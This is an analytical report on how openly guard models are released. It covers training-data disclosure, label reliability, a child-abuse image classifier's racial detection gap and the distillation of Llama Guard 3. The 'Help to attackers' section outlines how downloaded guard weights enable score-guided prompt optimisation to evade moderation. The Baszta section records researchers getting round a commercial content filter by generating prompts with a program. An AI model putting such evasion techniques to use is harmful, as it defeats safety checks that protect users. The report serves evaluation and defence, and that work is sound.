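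Shieldstral doesn't meet the Definition's standard because Mistral doesn't list the public datasets it used, and HaloGuard doesn't because Astroware hasn't published its data pipeline. NVIDIA's missing data wouldn't disqualify its guard if the company describes the data it can't legally share. LeanGuard comes closest to a full release.

### gpt-oss-safeguard: open weights from a closed process

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard as a research preview on 29 October 2025, after months of work with ROOST, an organisation that develops open-source tools for online safety. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes it as "a moderation model currently used in some of the most consequential products". OpenAI, however, says its products use an internal model called Safety Reasoner, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is an open-weight implementation of the same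 approach. OpenAI tested the two separately, and Safety Reasoner did slightly better on ToxicChat, a public set of user queries to a chatbot. Outsiders can therefore study a model similar to the one in OpenAI's products, but not that model itself.

OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its judgment of content under a written policy matched that of human experts. The announcement doesn't identify the experts, give the number of cases they judged, or make clear whether gpt-oss-safeguard was trained on the same cases.

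The test results for gpt-oss-safeguard are also hard to check. In the main internal test, the guard received several policies at once, and OpenAI counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy. Both sizes of the guard beat GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger general model, but the test set isn't public. OpenAI also used two public sets. For its own moderation data from 2022, it supplied internal policies, one of them adapted, and for ToxicChat it wrote a short prompt based on several policies. The announcement includes none of these texts, so outsiders who download the test items still have to guess the policy.

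ROOST emphasises that organisations can apply their own rules instead of OpenAI's. This partly answers John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell quoted by Nolan, who fears that one company's view of safety could become the industry's. But a written policy can't define every word. If a policy prohibits "graphic" violence, the guard's training influences what it classifies as graphic. Without the training examples, users have to test the guard to find out where it applies such words differently than they would.

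### Harmful and private training data

Guard models are trained on threats, abuse and requests for help with crimes, which developers may be reluctant to publish. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), who work at the company Billennium, are unusually explicit about this reluctance in *Baszta*. Baszta is a Polish classifier with 124 million parameters and five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. The researchers keep its training corpus in access-controlled storage and want users to treat it as sensitive data, not as text to redistribute. The synthetic part includes 171 prompts labelled as both sexual content and crime because they refer to child abuse or trafficking.

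The developers' account of the corpus weakens the case for withholding all of it. They describe these prompts as short and non-graphic, and the self-harm prompts contain no method details. Synthetic prompts make up only 1,294 of the 26,248 training samples, about 5%, and much of the rest comes from corpora that were already public. Other researchers publish similar material, such as Wang and Li's translated collection.

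Harmful content in a corpus doesn't justify withholding its harmless records. In HaloGuard's corpus, 65% of the 1.26 million records are harmless. If Astroware published only those, outsiders could investigate why the smaller guard flags about two-thirds of harmless prompts in Indic languages by counting the examples in each language and looking for bad translations.

Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold data, because real conversations can identify people even after a developer removes their names, and a message about self-harm could hurt its writer if it became public. Singh and colleagues attribute the gaps in NVIDIA's release to privacy rules as well as licences. The Definition's exception suits such cases, since the developer can withhold the messages but still describe how it collected, selected and labelled them.

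### Data from other people's collections

Developers often train on data that they are allowed to use but not to share. A dataset's host may require each user to accept terms before downloading it, and those terms may forbid sharing. Even without such restrictions, the law can be uncertain. The Initiative notes that a developer may be confident that its own use of a dataset is lawful but unable to promise that use in another country would be.

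*Baszta* shows how much a developer can disclose without releasing the corpus. Górski and colleagues name eight source collections, including the corpus of Bielik Guard, a rival Polish classifier. That corpus has 6,885 texts and more than 60,000 annotations by volunteers. The team explains that it labelled nothing by hand and mapped each publisher's labels onto its own five categories. It also gives the base model, training settings including the learning rate, and the approximate number of examples in each category.

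They are equally open about the synthetic data. They used gpt-5-chat, a commercial model, through Microsoft's Azure service. When they requested 200 self-harm prompts, the service's content filter let only 14 through, so they wrote a program that combines verbs, targets, actions and contexts into sentences. Somebody repeating the work might find that the filter now blocks a different share, and would need the program's word lists to get the same sentences. A researcher with access to the eight collections could still build a similar classifier, whereas Mistral's description of Shieldstral doesn't give enough information to do so.

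Górski and colleagues' list of training sources is useful even to people who never retrain the model. It includes the test data of PL-Guard, a Polish safety benchmark, so a reader could suspect from the list alone that the benchmark overlaps with the training data. Górski and colleagues found 899 of the benchmark's 900 examples in their training data and excluded the benchmark from their evaluation. Shieldstral's users can't look for overlaps this way, because Mistral names none of the model's training datasets. Restrictions on sharing a dataset can't explain that omission, since Mistral could name a dataset without sharing it.

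### Competition

Companies seldom cite competition as a reason for withholding information, though Astroware comes close when it calls an earlier guard's dataset "proprietary". The motive is plausible because a rival with the dataset could skip most of the expensive work. OpenAI describes collecting enough labelled examples for a classifier as slow and costly. Training on them can take little compute. Astroware trained its smaller guard in eight hours on two processors.

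Competition can also encourage companies to release weights. Nolan reports suspicions that OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard partly to catch up with Anthropic, which has a reputation among business customers for strong safety controls. By one estimate from July 2025, Anthropic had 32% of the business market for language models and OpenAI 25%. The suspected motive is speculation, but it fits the pattern in the table. A free guard attracts users and goodwill, and the developer can still keep the data that would help a rival build a better one.

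The Initiative allows for data that can't be shared because of privacy, copyright, legal uncertainty or the protection of Indigenous knowledge, but it doesn't mention commercial advantage. A company may reasonably want a return on 2,940 carefully written policy entries. A developer that withholds its data for business reasons can still offer a useful guard, but it shouldn't expect people to treat the guard as open source.

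Commercial secrecy also explains some omissions better than others. Astroware's constitution took original work, but the name of a public dataset is worth little to a competitor. The number of samples that Mistral's filter removed is worth even less, though it would help users judge how much the filtering shaped the guard. If competition were the only reason for secrecy, developers could release many such details and lose almost no advantage.

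### Help to attackers

David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, objects to publishing the guards themselves. He told Nolan that open models "can help attackers as well as defenders" because they make it easier to develop ways around this kind of safeguard.

When a guard runs on somebody else's server, an attacker usually sees only whether a prompt gets through, and the operator may notice thousands of failed attempts. Downloading the guard lets the attacker test prompts in private and read the exact score for each. A program can then change a prompt slightly, keep the change if the score falls, and repeat this hundreds of thousands of times. It can also use the weights to calculate which changes are most likely to lower the score. The final prompt may look like nonsense to a person. Nolan notes that strings found on open models sometimes work against closed ones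 too.

ROOST answers that closed safety systems concentrate risk, while open ones let researchers and developers improve the tools that protect people online. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says in ROOST's announcement that safety tools should be available for everyone to study, modify and reuse. ROOST also values open models because nobody can withdraw them once people have downloaded them. Users of Perspective API, which closes at the end of 2026, don't have that protection.

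Two researchers whom Nolan interviewed accept that the risk Krueger describes is real but still favour release. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expects "some kind of short-term pain" followed by defences that are harder to get around. That outcome depends on somebody using the attacks to improve the guard and on operators installing the new version. A downloaded guard doesn't update itself, so an old copy stays vulnerable to attacks published since its release.

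Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that determined attackers will succeed anyway. Without looking for one, his group found a method that got past all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. In his view, open guards are still useful against less determined people. But once an expert publishes a string that gets past a popular guard, less determined people can copy it. Openness therefore does the most damage when many operators use the same guard with the same settings. An operator can reduce this risk by training the guard further or adding a second check, although neither guarantees that a copied attack will fail.

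The case for releasing general moderation guards seems stronger than the case for withholding them. Small companies that couldn't train their own get some protection, and closed systems haven't kept skilled attackers out. That could change for a guard that is the only barrier to something very dangerous.

Either way, Krueger's objection doesn't explain the pattern in the table, because it is an argument against publishing weights, and the weights of all seven guards are public. An attacker who has the weights can search for weaknesses directly and gains comparatively little from the training data. Defenders gain more, because the data can show them why a weakness exists and what to add in the next version. The data does give attackers one extra opportunity, since if they know that a developer will collect new examples from a certain public source, they can plant misleading ones there. That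 risk justifies care with sources that anyone can edit, but it doesn't justify hiding a list of fixed datasets.

### Child sexual abuse material

Images of child sexual abuse are the extreme case of withheld data, because possessing them is a crime in most countries and each viewing harms the victim again. No developer can publish such a training set, and outside researchers can't simply collect their own. Platforms detect known images by hash matching, which compares an upload with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have verified. New images have no stored fingerprint, so platforms also need classifiers to detect them.

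On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child abuse and whether AI may have generated it. OpenAI has not made the weights public, but it offers free access through an online interface to organisations it approves. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that applicants must be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US non-profit. The argument that open weights help attackers is stronger here than for a general guard, since anyone with the weights could privately test which illegal images would escape detection. However, these restrictions also prevent users from keeping a fixed copy of the classifier and researchers without approval from testing it.

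OpenAI published a model card instead of the data, and ROOST calls it the first for any classifier of this kind. The card (OpenAI, 2026) covers the model's architecture, the dataset's composition and handling, deduplication, training, how OpenAI chose the final version, and known limitations. OpenAI trained and tested the model with the Center's help, on access-controlled images from past cases. In the card, OpenAI reports results by age, race and sex, and says that the classifier performs less well on images of the youngest children and hasn't been tested on video.

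Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images uploaded by users, the new classifier flags 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. An image flagged by the new classifier is therefore about twice as likely to show abuse as one flagged by the existing tool (1/0.52 ≈ 1.9). These figures only compare the two tools, so they don't show how many abusive images both miss.

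Results from early partners measure different things. Reviewers at fal, an AI company, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse images, which is the precision of those flags. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is recall on one type of content. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but a ban depends on more than whether the flag was correct.

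The most serious finding is a racial gap in detection. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal detected about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported groups. It therefore missed about 39% of the images tagged as showing Black children and 10% to 16% of those in the other groups. If the test images resemble real cases, abuse of Black children is two and a half to four times as likely to escape detection.

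Rodriguez and colleagues still think the card advances child safety. They credit OpenAI with making the gap visible and expect it to find the cause and show improvement. Because other developers of such classifiers publish no cards, nobody knows whether their products do better or worse. But the reviewers aren't all independent. One of them, Camille François, is the founding president of ROOST, which connected the classifier to its free review software for the launch.

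Their article also gives a reason for secrecy that applies to any guard. Companies fear criticism and legal liability if they reveal their failures. A developer that publishes a racial gap attracts headlines and looks worse than a competitor that never measured one. ROOST calls this a "tragedy of first movers". A shared test would reduce this disadvantage by exposing every developer's errors at once. OpenAI calls for independent benchmarks of this kind in its card, and ROOST has begun studying how accurate the existing tools are.

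The card shows that developers can describe data they can't share, which weakens the case for saying little about ordinary guards. OpenAI couldn't legally publish any of the training images, but it described the dataset's origin and composition and reported errors by group. Its announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard, a text model with downloadable weights, doesn't describe the training data. Mistral could name Shieldstral's public datasets without publishing any harmful sentences.

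## Who labelled the training examples, and how reliable are the labels?

Developers who name their training data tend to name the same few datasets: Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, BeaverTails, ToxicChat, WildGuardMix and NVIDIA's Aegis. Other researchers relabel, translate and merge these, so a prompt from 2022 can appear in several later collections. The text usually stays the same, but its label may come from a paid annotator in one collection, GPT-4 in another and another guard model in a third. These labellers disagree often enough to affect what a guard learns and how well it appears to perform.

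### Five corpora and their descendants

Anthropic's data consists largely of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies. The best-known part, HH-RLHF, records which of two replies a person preferred. It does not label the prompts, so anyone who uses them to train a guard model has to label them, as Meta's red team did for Llama Guard.

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes how other datasets reused the same prompts. One of them, BeaverTails, combines these prompts with a second collection and adds replies from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Crowdworkers judged each exchange against 14 harm categories. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that one worker judged each of the 30,207 exchanges in the first version, while exchanges in the larger second version received 3.34 judgments on average.

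For the first Aegis dataset, NVIDIA had a Mistral model reply to prompts from HH-RLHF. *AEGIS* (2024) reports that 12 annotators labelled the data and that a quality team checked 10–15% of each batch. The annotators gave each dialogue one label, so anyone who reuses that label for the prompt alone may mark an innocent question as harmful because of the reply. *Aegis2.0* (2025) describes a similar team, which averaged 12 trained annotators over six months.

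The *ToxicChat* (2023) dataset contains prompts that users typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna over two weeks in spring 2023. The researchers apparently labelled the prompts themselves.

WildGuardMix relies mainly on machine labels. About 87% of its 86,759 training items are synthetic, and their labels come from GPT-4 or from the instruction that produced the text, such as a request for harmful prompts. Another 9,491 prompts come from Anthropic's data. NVIDIA's annotators had already labelled 3,099 of these for Aegis, but Rao and colleagues relabelled them with GPT-4. OpenAI's Moderation API, an online classifier, labelled a further 1,888 real user prompts. In Rao and colleagues' tests, it had an F1 of 9.6 out of 100 on 239 prompts, all of them harmful, which means it caught about 5% of them. Its "benign" labels are therefore doubtful, though they cover only about 1% of the training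 items.

Later projects relabel or merge existing datasets. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) relabels BeaverTails and a sister dataset, SafeRLHF, with IBM's guard Granite Guardian because the original labels follow different criteria. *ExpGuard* (2026) merges Aegis 2.0 with Anthropic's HH-RLHF, although Aegis 2.0 already draws on HH-RLHF. Removing near-duplicates cut the Aegis prompts from 30,007 to 21,734 and the HH-RLHF prompts from 42,537 to 6,427. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combines parts of nine datasets into a benchmark called GuardZoo. Nearly four-fifths of its 32,460 items come from Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix, ToxicChat and BeaverTails.

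| Corpus | Source of the prompts | Who or what labelled it | Some later uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | People talking to a chatbot | People comparing two replies | Llama Guard, BeaverTails, Aegis, WildGuardMix |
| BeaverTails | Anthropic's data and one other collection | Crowdworkers | Relabelled by Granite Guardian; translated into Chinese; merged into GuardZoo |
| ToxicChat | Users of the Vicuna demonstration | Apparently the researchers | Translated into Chinese; merged into GuardZoo |
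| Aegis 1.0 and 2.0 | Anthropic's data, later with other collections | About 12 trained annotators | 1.0: relabelled for WildGuardMix; 2.0: merged into ExpGuard's data and GuardZoo |
| WildGuardMix, training part | Mostly synthetic | Mostly GPT-4 | Translated into Chinese; merged into GuardZoo |

Wang and Li's Chinese collection draws on both WildGuardMix and PolyGuard. *HaloGuard 1.0* points out that PolyGuard's test prompts are partly translations of WildGuardMix, so the same English prompt could have entered the collection through both datasets.

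Accounts of who labelled a dataset also become less accurate as the dataset is reused. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes the labels in WildGuardMix's training part as human-annotated, then adds harm categories chosen by GPT-4.1. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) states that people verified or relabelled WildGuardMix's prompts after automatic filtering. Rao and colleagues report that people checked only a sample of 500 training items and labelled a separate test set of 1,725 exchanges. A developer who trusted the later descriptions would believe that people had judged nearly 87,000 training items.

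### Relabelling the data

The 500-item check gives a first estimate of how reliable GPT-4's labels are. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4 on whether the prompt was harmful for 92% of items, on whether the chatbot had refused for 95%, and on whether the reply was harmful for only 82%.

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) relabelled the prompts in WildGuardMix's English training data that were hardest to classify. To find them, they trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the data, ran them on the rest, and selected prompts with an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Six university students labelled these prompts without seeing the original labels. After the researchers removed unusable items, 1,275 prompts remained. The students' labels matched WildGuardMix's on 72.5% of them, while 15.2% moved from safe to harmful and 12.3%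 from harmful to safe. Labels moved from safe to harmful for 18.7% of adversarial prompts, which disguise what the user wants, and 7.0% of direct ones. The original labelling may have missed disguised harm that people could recognise.

It would be wrong to conclude that 27.5% of WildGuardMix's labels are mistaken. Classifiers tend to be unsure where the training labels are inconsistent, so the selection favours doubtful labels. The students also disagreed with one another. To measure this, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

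κ = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where *a* is the share of items on which two annotators agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance. The students' kappa was 0.55. If half the prompts are harmful, *c* is 0.5 and a kappa of 0.55 corresponds to 77.5% agreement. By this estimate, the students agreed with each other only slightly more often than with the dataset. Their labels were still somewhat better for training. When Ferrao and colleagues substituted them for the original labels and changed nothing else, a guard's average F1 rose from 0.800 to 0.811.

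Chance also makes ToxicChat's labels look more consistent than they are. Its annotators agreed on 96.11% of prompts, but only 7.22% are toxic. Two people who each labelled that share toxic at random would agree 86.6% of the time, so the kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.71.

Using language models as annotators doesn't remove the disagreement. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five models judge replies from BeaverTails' category for drugs and weapons. Any two models disagreed on 10–20% of the replies, even when both models came from the same family. The researchers estimate that new human annotators could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels in the 30,000-item version of BeaverTails. This estimate extrapolates from models to people and from one category to all 14, but it is plausible because BeaverTails'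 own crowdworkers disagreed on about 18% of safety labels.

The guard developer FutureAGI reports a similar rate of label changes in a larger and more varied collection. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) combined public datasets, including ToxicChat and WildGuardMix's test set, with private company data. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial language model, to review every label. Its labels differed from the originals for 20.9% of the 48,218 texts and 20.3% of the 17,004 images. Of the text changes, 9,738 were from violation to compliant and only 341 were from compliant to violation. The company's rule was to keep the label of any image already marked as a violation, so it would have applied only 1,353 of the 3,457 proposed image changes.

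Avinash and colleagues regard the changes to the text labels as corrections of crude, keyword-based labels. Some probably are, but the researchers checked only samples of the changes and don't report how often they agreed with Gemini. Before the review, they also converted each dataset's labels to their own four categories (toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection), so a changed label may correct a poor conversion instead of an annotator's mistake. Gemini may also be more lenient than the original annotators. The 20.9% therefore measures disagreement between labellers, and the share of wrong labels could be well below it.

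### Mistakes and policy disagreements

Annotators sometimes do the task incorrectly, and sometimes follow the instructions but disagree about what the policy requires. Oesterling and colleagues found both in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated each of 350 chatbot conversations. For each annotator, they derived rules that predict the person's verdicts from simple features of the text, such as a mention of weapons or a change of subject. They then compared these rules with those of safety experts.

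The annotators were instructed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but some marked a conversation as unsafe whenever the user had written something harmful, even if the chatbot had responded safely. These labels contradict the instructions, so they are errors that clearer training or spot checks could prevent.

In another conversation, a user argues that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot responds warmly about the wonders of nature and asks, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" Millennial annotators tended to rate this reply unsafe, while older ones were more likely to accept it. Both groups can defend their answer because the policy doesn't specify whether a chatbot may change the subject or has to correct the user. Whoever owns the policy has to decide that, since better annotator training wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

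Dataset creators usually resolve both kinds of conflict by majority vote and publish only the winning label. A guard trained on that label learns one answer to the Mount Everest question, and its users can't tell that anyone disputed it. A company with a strict policy on misinformation could install the guard without knowing that it was trained on the more lenient label.

### Astroware's review of its own failures

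The same problem affects test sets, where a wrong label counts against a guard that gave the right answer. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, Astroware reviewed 1,420 cases in which its guards' verdicts differed from the labels of English benchmarks. It compared each case with its own written policy and classified 731 as benchmark mislabels, 648 as guard errors and 41 as too ambiguous to decide. Correcting the mislabels raised the smaller guard's F1 from 0.909 to 0.953 and lowered its rate of missed harmful prompts from 9.5% to 3.1%.

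Some of the published examples are convincing. One benchmark labels "Write a plan for world domination" as harmful, a label that is hard to defend under any reasonable policy. "Tell me a joke about men" is less clear, since a company could sensibly ban jokes about either sex. Astroware counts both as mislabels because both labels conflict with its policy. The 731 cases therefore mix annotators' errors with differences between two policies, and Astroware doesn't report how many of each there are.

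Astroware was also judging its own product, though it accepted about 97% of the false alarms as real errors and attributed 77% of the apparent misses to the benchmarks. This imbalance is consistent with *Protect*, where nearly all the label changes for text went from violation to compliant. But Astroware reviewed only the guard's failures. If a benchmark wrongly labels a harmful prompt as safe and the guard passes it, the guard gets credit for a correct answer, and this review would have missed the error. Correcting only the failures can therefore only raise the score. Astroware calls the corrected figures conservative because it didn't review every failure, but reviewing the successes as well could lower them.

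A fairer test would give independent reviewers a random sample of successes and failures and hide both the guard's verdict and the original label. WildGuardMix's test set has a milder version of the same weakness. After three people labelled each item, Rao and colleagues rechecked only the items where GPT-4 disagreed with the annotators' label, so any mistake that GPT-4 shared with the annotators stayed in the test set.

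### The effect of wrong labels on a score

Suppose a test set has 500 harmful and 500 safe prompts, and a guard judges all of them correctly. Somebody then flips 10% of the labels at random.

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, all flagged | 450 | 50 |
| Safe prompts, all passed | 50 | 450 |

The perfect guard flags 500 prompts, of which 450 are labelled "harmful", so its precision is 0.90. In total, 500 prompts in the test are labelled "harmful", and the guard flags 450 of them, so its recall is also 0.90. Its F1 score is therefore 0.90, while a guard that copied all 100 labelling mistakes would score 1.00.

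The loss is greater when harmful prompts are rare. If 7.22% of prompts are harmful, as in ToxicChat, flipping 2% of the labels limits a perfect guard to an F1 of about 0.88. Out of 1,000 prompts, about 71 harmful ones keep the right label, but about 19 safe ones are now labelled harmful, and the guard's correct "safe" answers on those count as misses.

Annotator agreement also gives a rough ceiling for scores on WildGuardMix's test set. Its three annotators had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.55 on whether a prompt is harmful. If their errors were independent and equally common on harmful and safe prompts, each annotator would be wrong about 13% of the time, and a majority of the three about 4.5% of the time. A perfect guard would then score roughly 0.95. The larger HaloGuard scores slightly higher, at 0.962. The labels may be cleaner than this estimate, partly because they were rechecked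 with GPT-4, or the guard may have learned some labelling habits as well as the policy. Either way, a difference of one or two points between guards near this ceiling is weak evidence that one is better.

### How a teacher's blind spots reach its students

Random errors in training labels do surprisingly little harm. Na deliberately flipped some of LeanGuard's training labels, and the guard lost only 0.81 F1 points for every 10% flipped. With 30% of the labels wrong, its F1 score was still 80.56. When errors are random, most examples of any given kind still have the right label, so the guard can learn the correct rule from those.

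A teacher model, which labels the training data for a student model, makes errors that follow a pattern. Suppose 1% of a corpus consists of requests for private individuals' home addresses, and the teacher labels all of them safe. The overall error rate is only 1%, far lower than in Na's experiment, but every label for this kind of request is wrong. The student learns that such requests are safe, and more examples labelled by the same teacher reinforce the error. If the developer also uses the teacher to label the test set, the test counts the student's mistakes on these requests as correct answers.

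Cruz Filho and colleagues found two such blind spots when they used Llama Guard 3 as a teacher, and they corrected the affected labels before training. The teacher and its students were also all weak on harmful advice and non-violent crime, where none scored an F1 above 0.42. The students may have inherited this weakness from the teacher, but the researchers think vague category definitions are the more likely cause.

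A guard model can outperform the teacher model that labelled its training data. WildGuard, trained largely on GPT-4's labels, detected harmful adversarial prompts better than GPT-4, with an F1 of 85.5 against 81.6. The way Rao and colleagues built these prompts may explain the result. They started with plain requests intended as harmful or benign and then disguised them, so the intended label was available without GPT-4 having to classify the disguised version. Developers can use this method to avoid a teacher's errors on disguised prompts, provided that the teacher judges the plain requests correctly.

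### Weak evidence from agreement among guards

Some developers combine several guards in the hope that their errors cancel out. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4 and GuardReasoner-VL to label requests and replies about images in *SafeAtlas-VL*. The three guards often disagreed, so the researchers converted their combined verdicts into a five-level scale instead of taking a majority vote. The top and bottom levels require all three to agree. Human reviewers judged 94.3% of the 4,500 items they checked to be correct, a figure that also covers images labelled by other models.

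Agreement between guards is weaker evidence that a label is correct when the guards make the same mistakes. Suppose three guards are each right on 90% of items. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 72.9% of items and all three are wrong on 0.1%, so when they agree, they are wrong about once in 700 cases. Now suppose all three share a blind spot that covers 5% of items and make independent errors on the rest. When they agree, they are now wrong about once in 17 cases, even though each guard is still right on 90% of items. Measuring each guard's accuracy separately therefore can't show whether they share a blind spot.

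Many guards may share blind spots because they have training data or a base model in common. *TRACE* (2026) lists HH-RLHF among the training sources of the first three generations of Llama Guard and of Google's ShieldGemma. NVIDIA's first Aegis guard was made by training Llama Guard further, so it started with whatever Llama Guard had learned. Guards trained on the same prompts may all be weak on topics missing from those prompts, even if different people labelled the prompts for each guard. Guards trained on the same labels can also repeat the same labelling errors. WildGuard and GLiGuard were both trained on WildGuardMix, so when they agree on a prompt, both may be reproducing the same GPT-4 judgment.

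General language models can agree on a wrong label if they were trained on similar text and similar safety rules. Mo and colleagues had models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic relabel GuardZoo's 32,460 items and accepted a label when all three agreed on both the verdict and the harm categories. That settled 20,133 items, and human annotators decided the other 12,327. Using models from three companies reduces the risk that one company's rules determine the result. But the annotators judged only the disputed items, so the benchmark doesn't show how often all three models were wrong together. That rate could be estimated by having people label a few hundred of the undisputed items without seeing the models' answers.

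## Can a guard model be rebuilt from public data?

A small team can use public data to build a guard model that scores about as high as a well-known one. Showing that the new guard makes the same decisions as the original is much harder, and nobody appears to have done so for a current guard. One of the most detailed public recipes dates from August 2026, when Cruz Filho and colleagues trained six small classifiers to imitate Meta's Llama Guard 3.

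### Distilling Llama Guard 3

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In the classic version, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, so a prompt the teacher scores as 55% likely to be harmful affects the student differently from one scored at 99%. Cruz Filho and colleagues used only the teacher's final answers, which are "safe" or "unsafe" plus the codes of any violated categories.

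The researchers used 24 public datasets, 19 for training and five for testing. To choose a teacher model, they compared guards of up to 8 billion parameters, the largest their graphics card could handle, and Llama Guard 3 8B performed best. It labelled about 97,000 prompts in 7.9 hours. It read at most 512 tokens of each prompt, so it would have missed any harm that appeared only after that point. The researchers then converted Meta's categories into seven broader ones, such as self-harm and illicit acts.

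The stored files keep the teacher's original labels. The training program corrects some of them each time it loads the data, so anyone with the files could inspect the teacher's mistakes or switch the corrections off. One correction adds the "sensitive information" code to 1,711 synthetic records of personal data, which the teacher often labeled safe. Another applies to AdvBench and HarmBench, which contain only harmful requests, so a "safe" label there must be wrong. For prompts with that label, the program uses the label from the smaller Llama Guard 3 1B instead, which resolved about 140 cases. If that model also labels the prompt "safe", the program uses the category from the source dataset (11 cases). It drops the 90 prompts that remain unresolved.

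To keep test prompts out of the training data, the pipeline standardises the text of each prompt and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that identical texts share. It then deletes any training prompt whose hash matches that of a test prompt. A paraphrase has a different hash, so the pipeline also has an optional filter for near-duplicates. The researchers don't report how many prompts either step removed.

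About two-thirds of the training prompts are safe, and only about 1,300 concern self-harm. A student could ignore that category and still be right almost every time. To prevent this, the neural students' training loss gives examples that belong to a category the weight

w = min(12, √(n₋ / n₊)),

where n₊ is the number of prompts in the category and n₋ the number outside it. For self-harm the weight is about 8.6, so missing a self-harm prompt costs the student 8.6 times as much as an equally confident false alarm. This was the only part of the recipe with a clear effect. Without the weights, one student's recall fell from 0.49 to 0.26.

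### Results on 6,361 test prompts

The simplest student counts words and short character sequences. TextCNN and BiLSTM are small neural networks trained from scratch, and MiniLM and DistilBERT are encoders. The last student is a half-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5. The table gives each model's macro-F1, the plain average of its F1 scores on the seven categories, and its false-positive rate on harmless prompts. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

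| Model | Development set (1,585 prompts) | Balanced set (1,176) | Adversarial set (3,000) | False-positive rate (600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 0.545 (0.502–0.583) | 0.556 (0.524–0.586) | 0.588 (0.566–0.610) | 4.8% (3.2–6.5) |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.522 (0.478–0.561) | 0.545 (0.512–0.575) | 0.598 (0.575–0.618) | 11.5% (9.0–14.0) |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 0.508 (0.465–0.542) | 0.503 (0.472–0.535) | 0.568 (0.545–0.590) | 3.8% (2.3–5.3) |
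| DistilBERT, 66M | 0.525 (0.482–0.562) | 0.500 (0.468–0.529) | 0.618 (0.594–0.641) | 10.3% (8.0–12.8) |
| MiniLM, 22M | 0.532 (0.491–0.565) | 0.499 (0.468–0.527) | 0.596 (0.572–0.618) | 20.7% (17.5–23.8) |
| Word counts | 0.494 (0.450–0.528) | 0.529 (0.499–0.553) | 0.533 (0.509–0.555) | 25.2% (21.7–28.5) |
| BiLSTM, 4M | 0.451 (0.406–0.487) | 0.439 (0.409–0.468) | 0.477 (0.452–0.502) | 20.3% (17.2–24.0) |
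| TextCNN, 4M | 0.435 (0.387–0.471) | 0.451 (0.420–0.479) | 0.502 (0.475–0.526) | 20.8% (17.7–24.5) |

On the balanced set, the teacher scores highest. The word counter is the best student, though it flags a quarter of harmless prompts. On the adversarial set, DistilBERT scores highest, but its interval overlaps with the teacher's, so Cruz Filho and colleagues claim only that it matches the teacher there.

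They make a stronger claim about false alarms, that the Qwen student's advantage over both versions of Llama Guard is statistically sound. That is true for the 1-billion-parameter version. But the student raised 23 false alarms out of 600 and the teacher raised 29, and the intervals overlap. The harmless test prompts also come from the same datasets as the training prompts, which may favour the students.

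The intervals come from resampling the test prompts 1,000 times. They show how much a score depends on the choice of test prompts, but not how much it would change if the researchers retrained the student.

Similar scores are also weak evidence that a student copies its teacher's decisions. Of the 5,761 harmful prompts, the teacher flags 4,241 and the Qwen student 4,078. If the teacher also flags every prompt the student flags, the two disagree on 163 prompts. If they never miss the same prompt, they disagree on 3,203, more than half. Cruz Filho and colleagues don't report the actual number of disagreements.

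An outsider can't yet reproduce much of the paper's work, although its title includes the word "reproducible". The researchers state that scripts can regenerate the corpus and that they have released the labelled version. However, they give no link to the scripts, the labelled data or the trained student models, and none of these appeared to be publicly available in early December 2026. Someone could still collect the 19 training datasets, which the paper names, and relabel them with Llama Guard 3, but they would have to guess the dataset versions and learning rates. Even verdict reproducibility is impossible without the student models' weights.

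### Leaving out non-commercial data

Each training prompt is labelled with its source's licence status, so the researchers could measure what a guard loses when trained only on data licensed for commercial use. They trained TextCNN once on that data and once on the full dataset. The non-commercial data consists of BeaverTails, ToxicChat and two Portuguese datasets. However, the researchers also state that every training prompt is in English, so the Portuguese data may not have been used.

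| | Commercial data only | All data |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 75,022 | 97,354 |
| Macro-F1, balanced set | 0.422 | 0.427 |
| Macro-F1, adversarial set | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| F1 on self-harm | 0.573 | 0.645 |
| False-positive rate | 16.7% | 19.3% |

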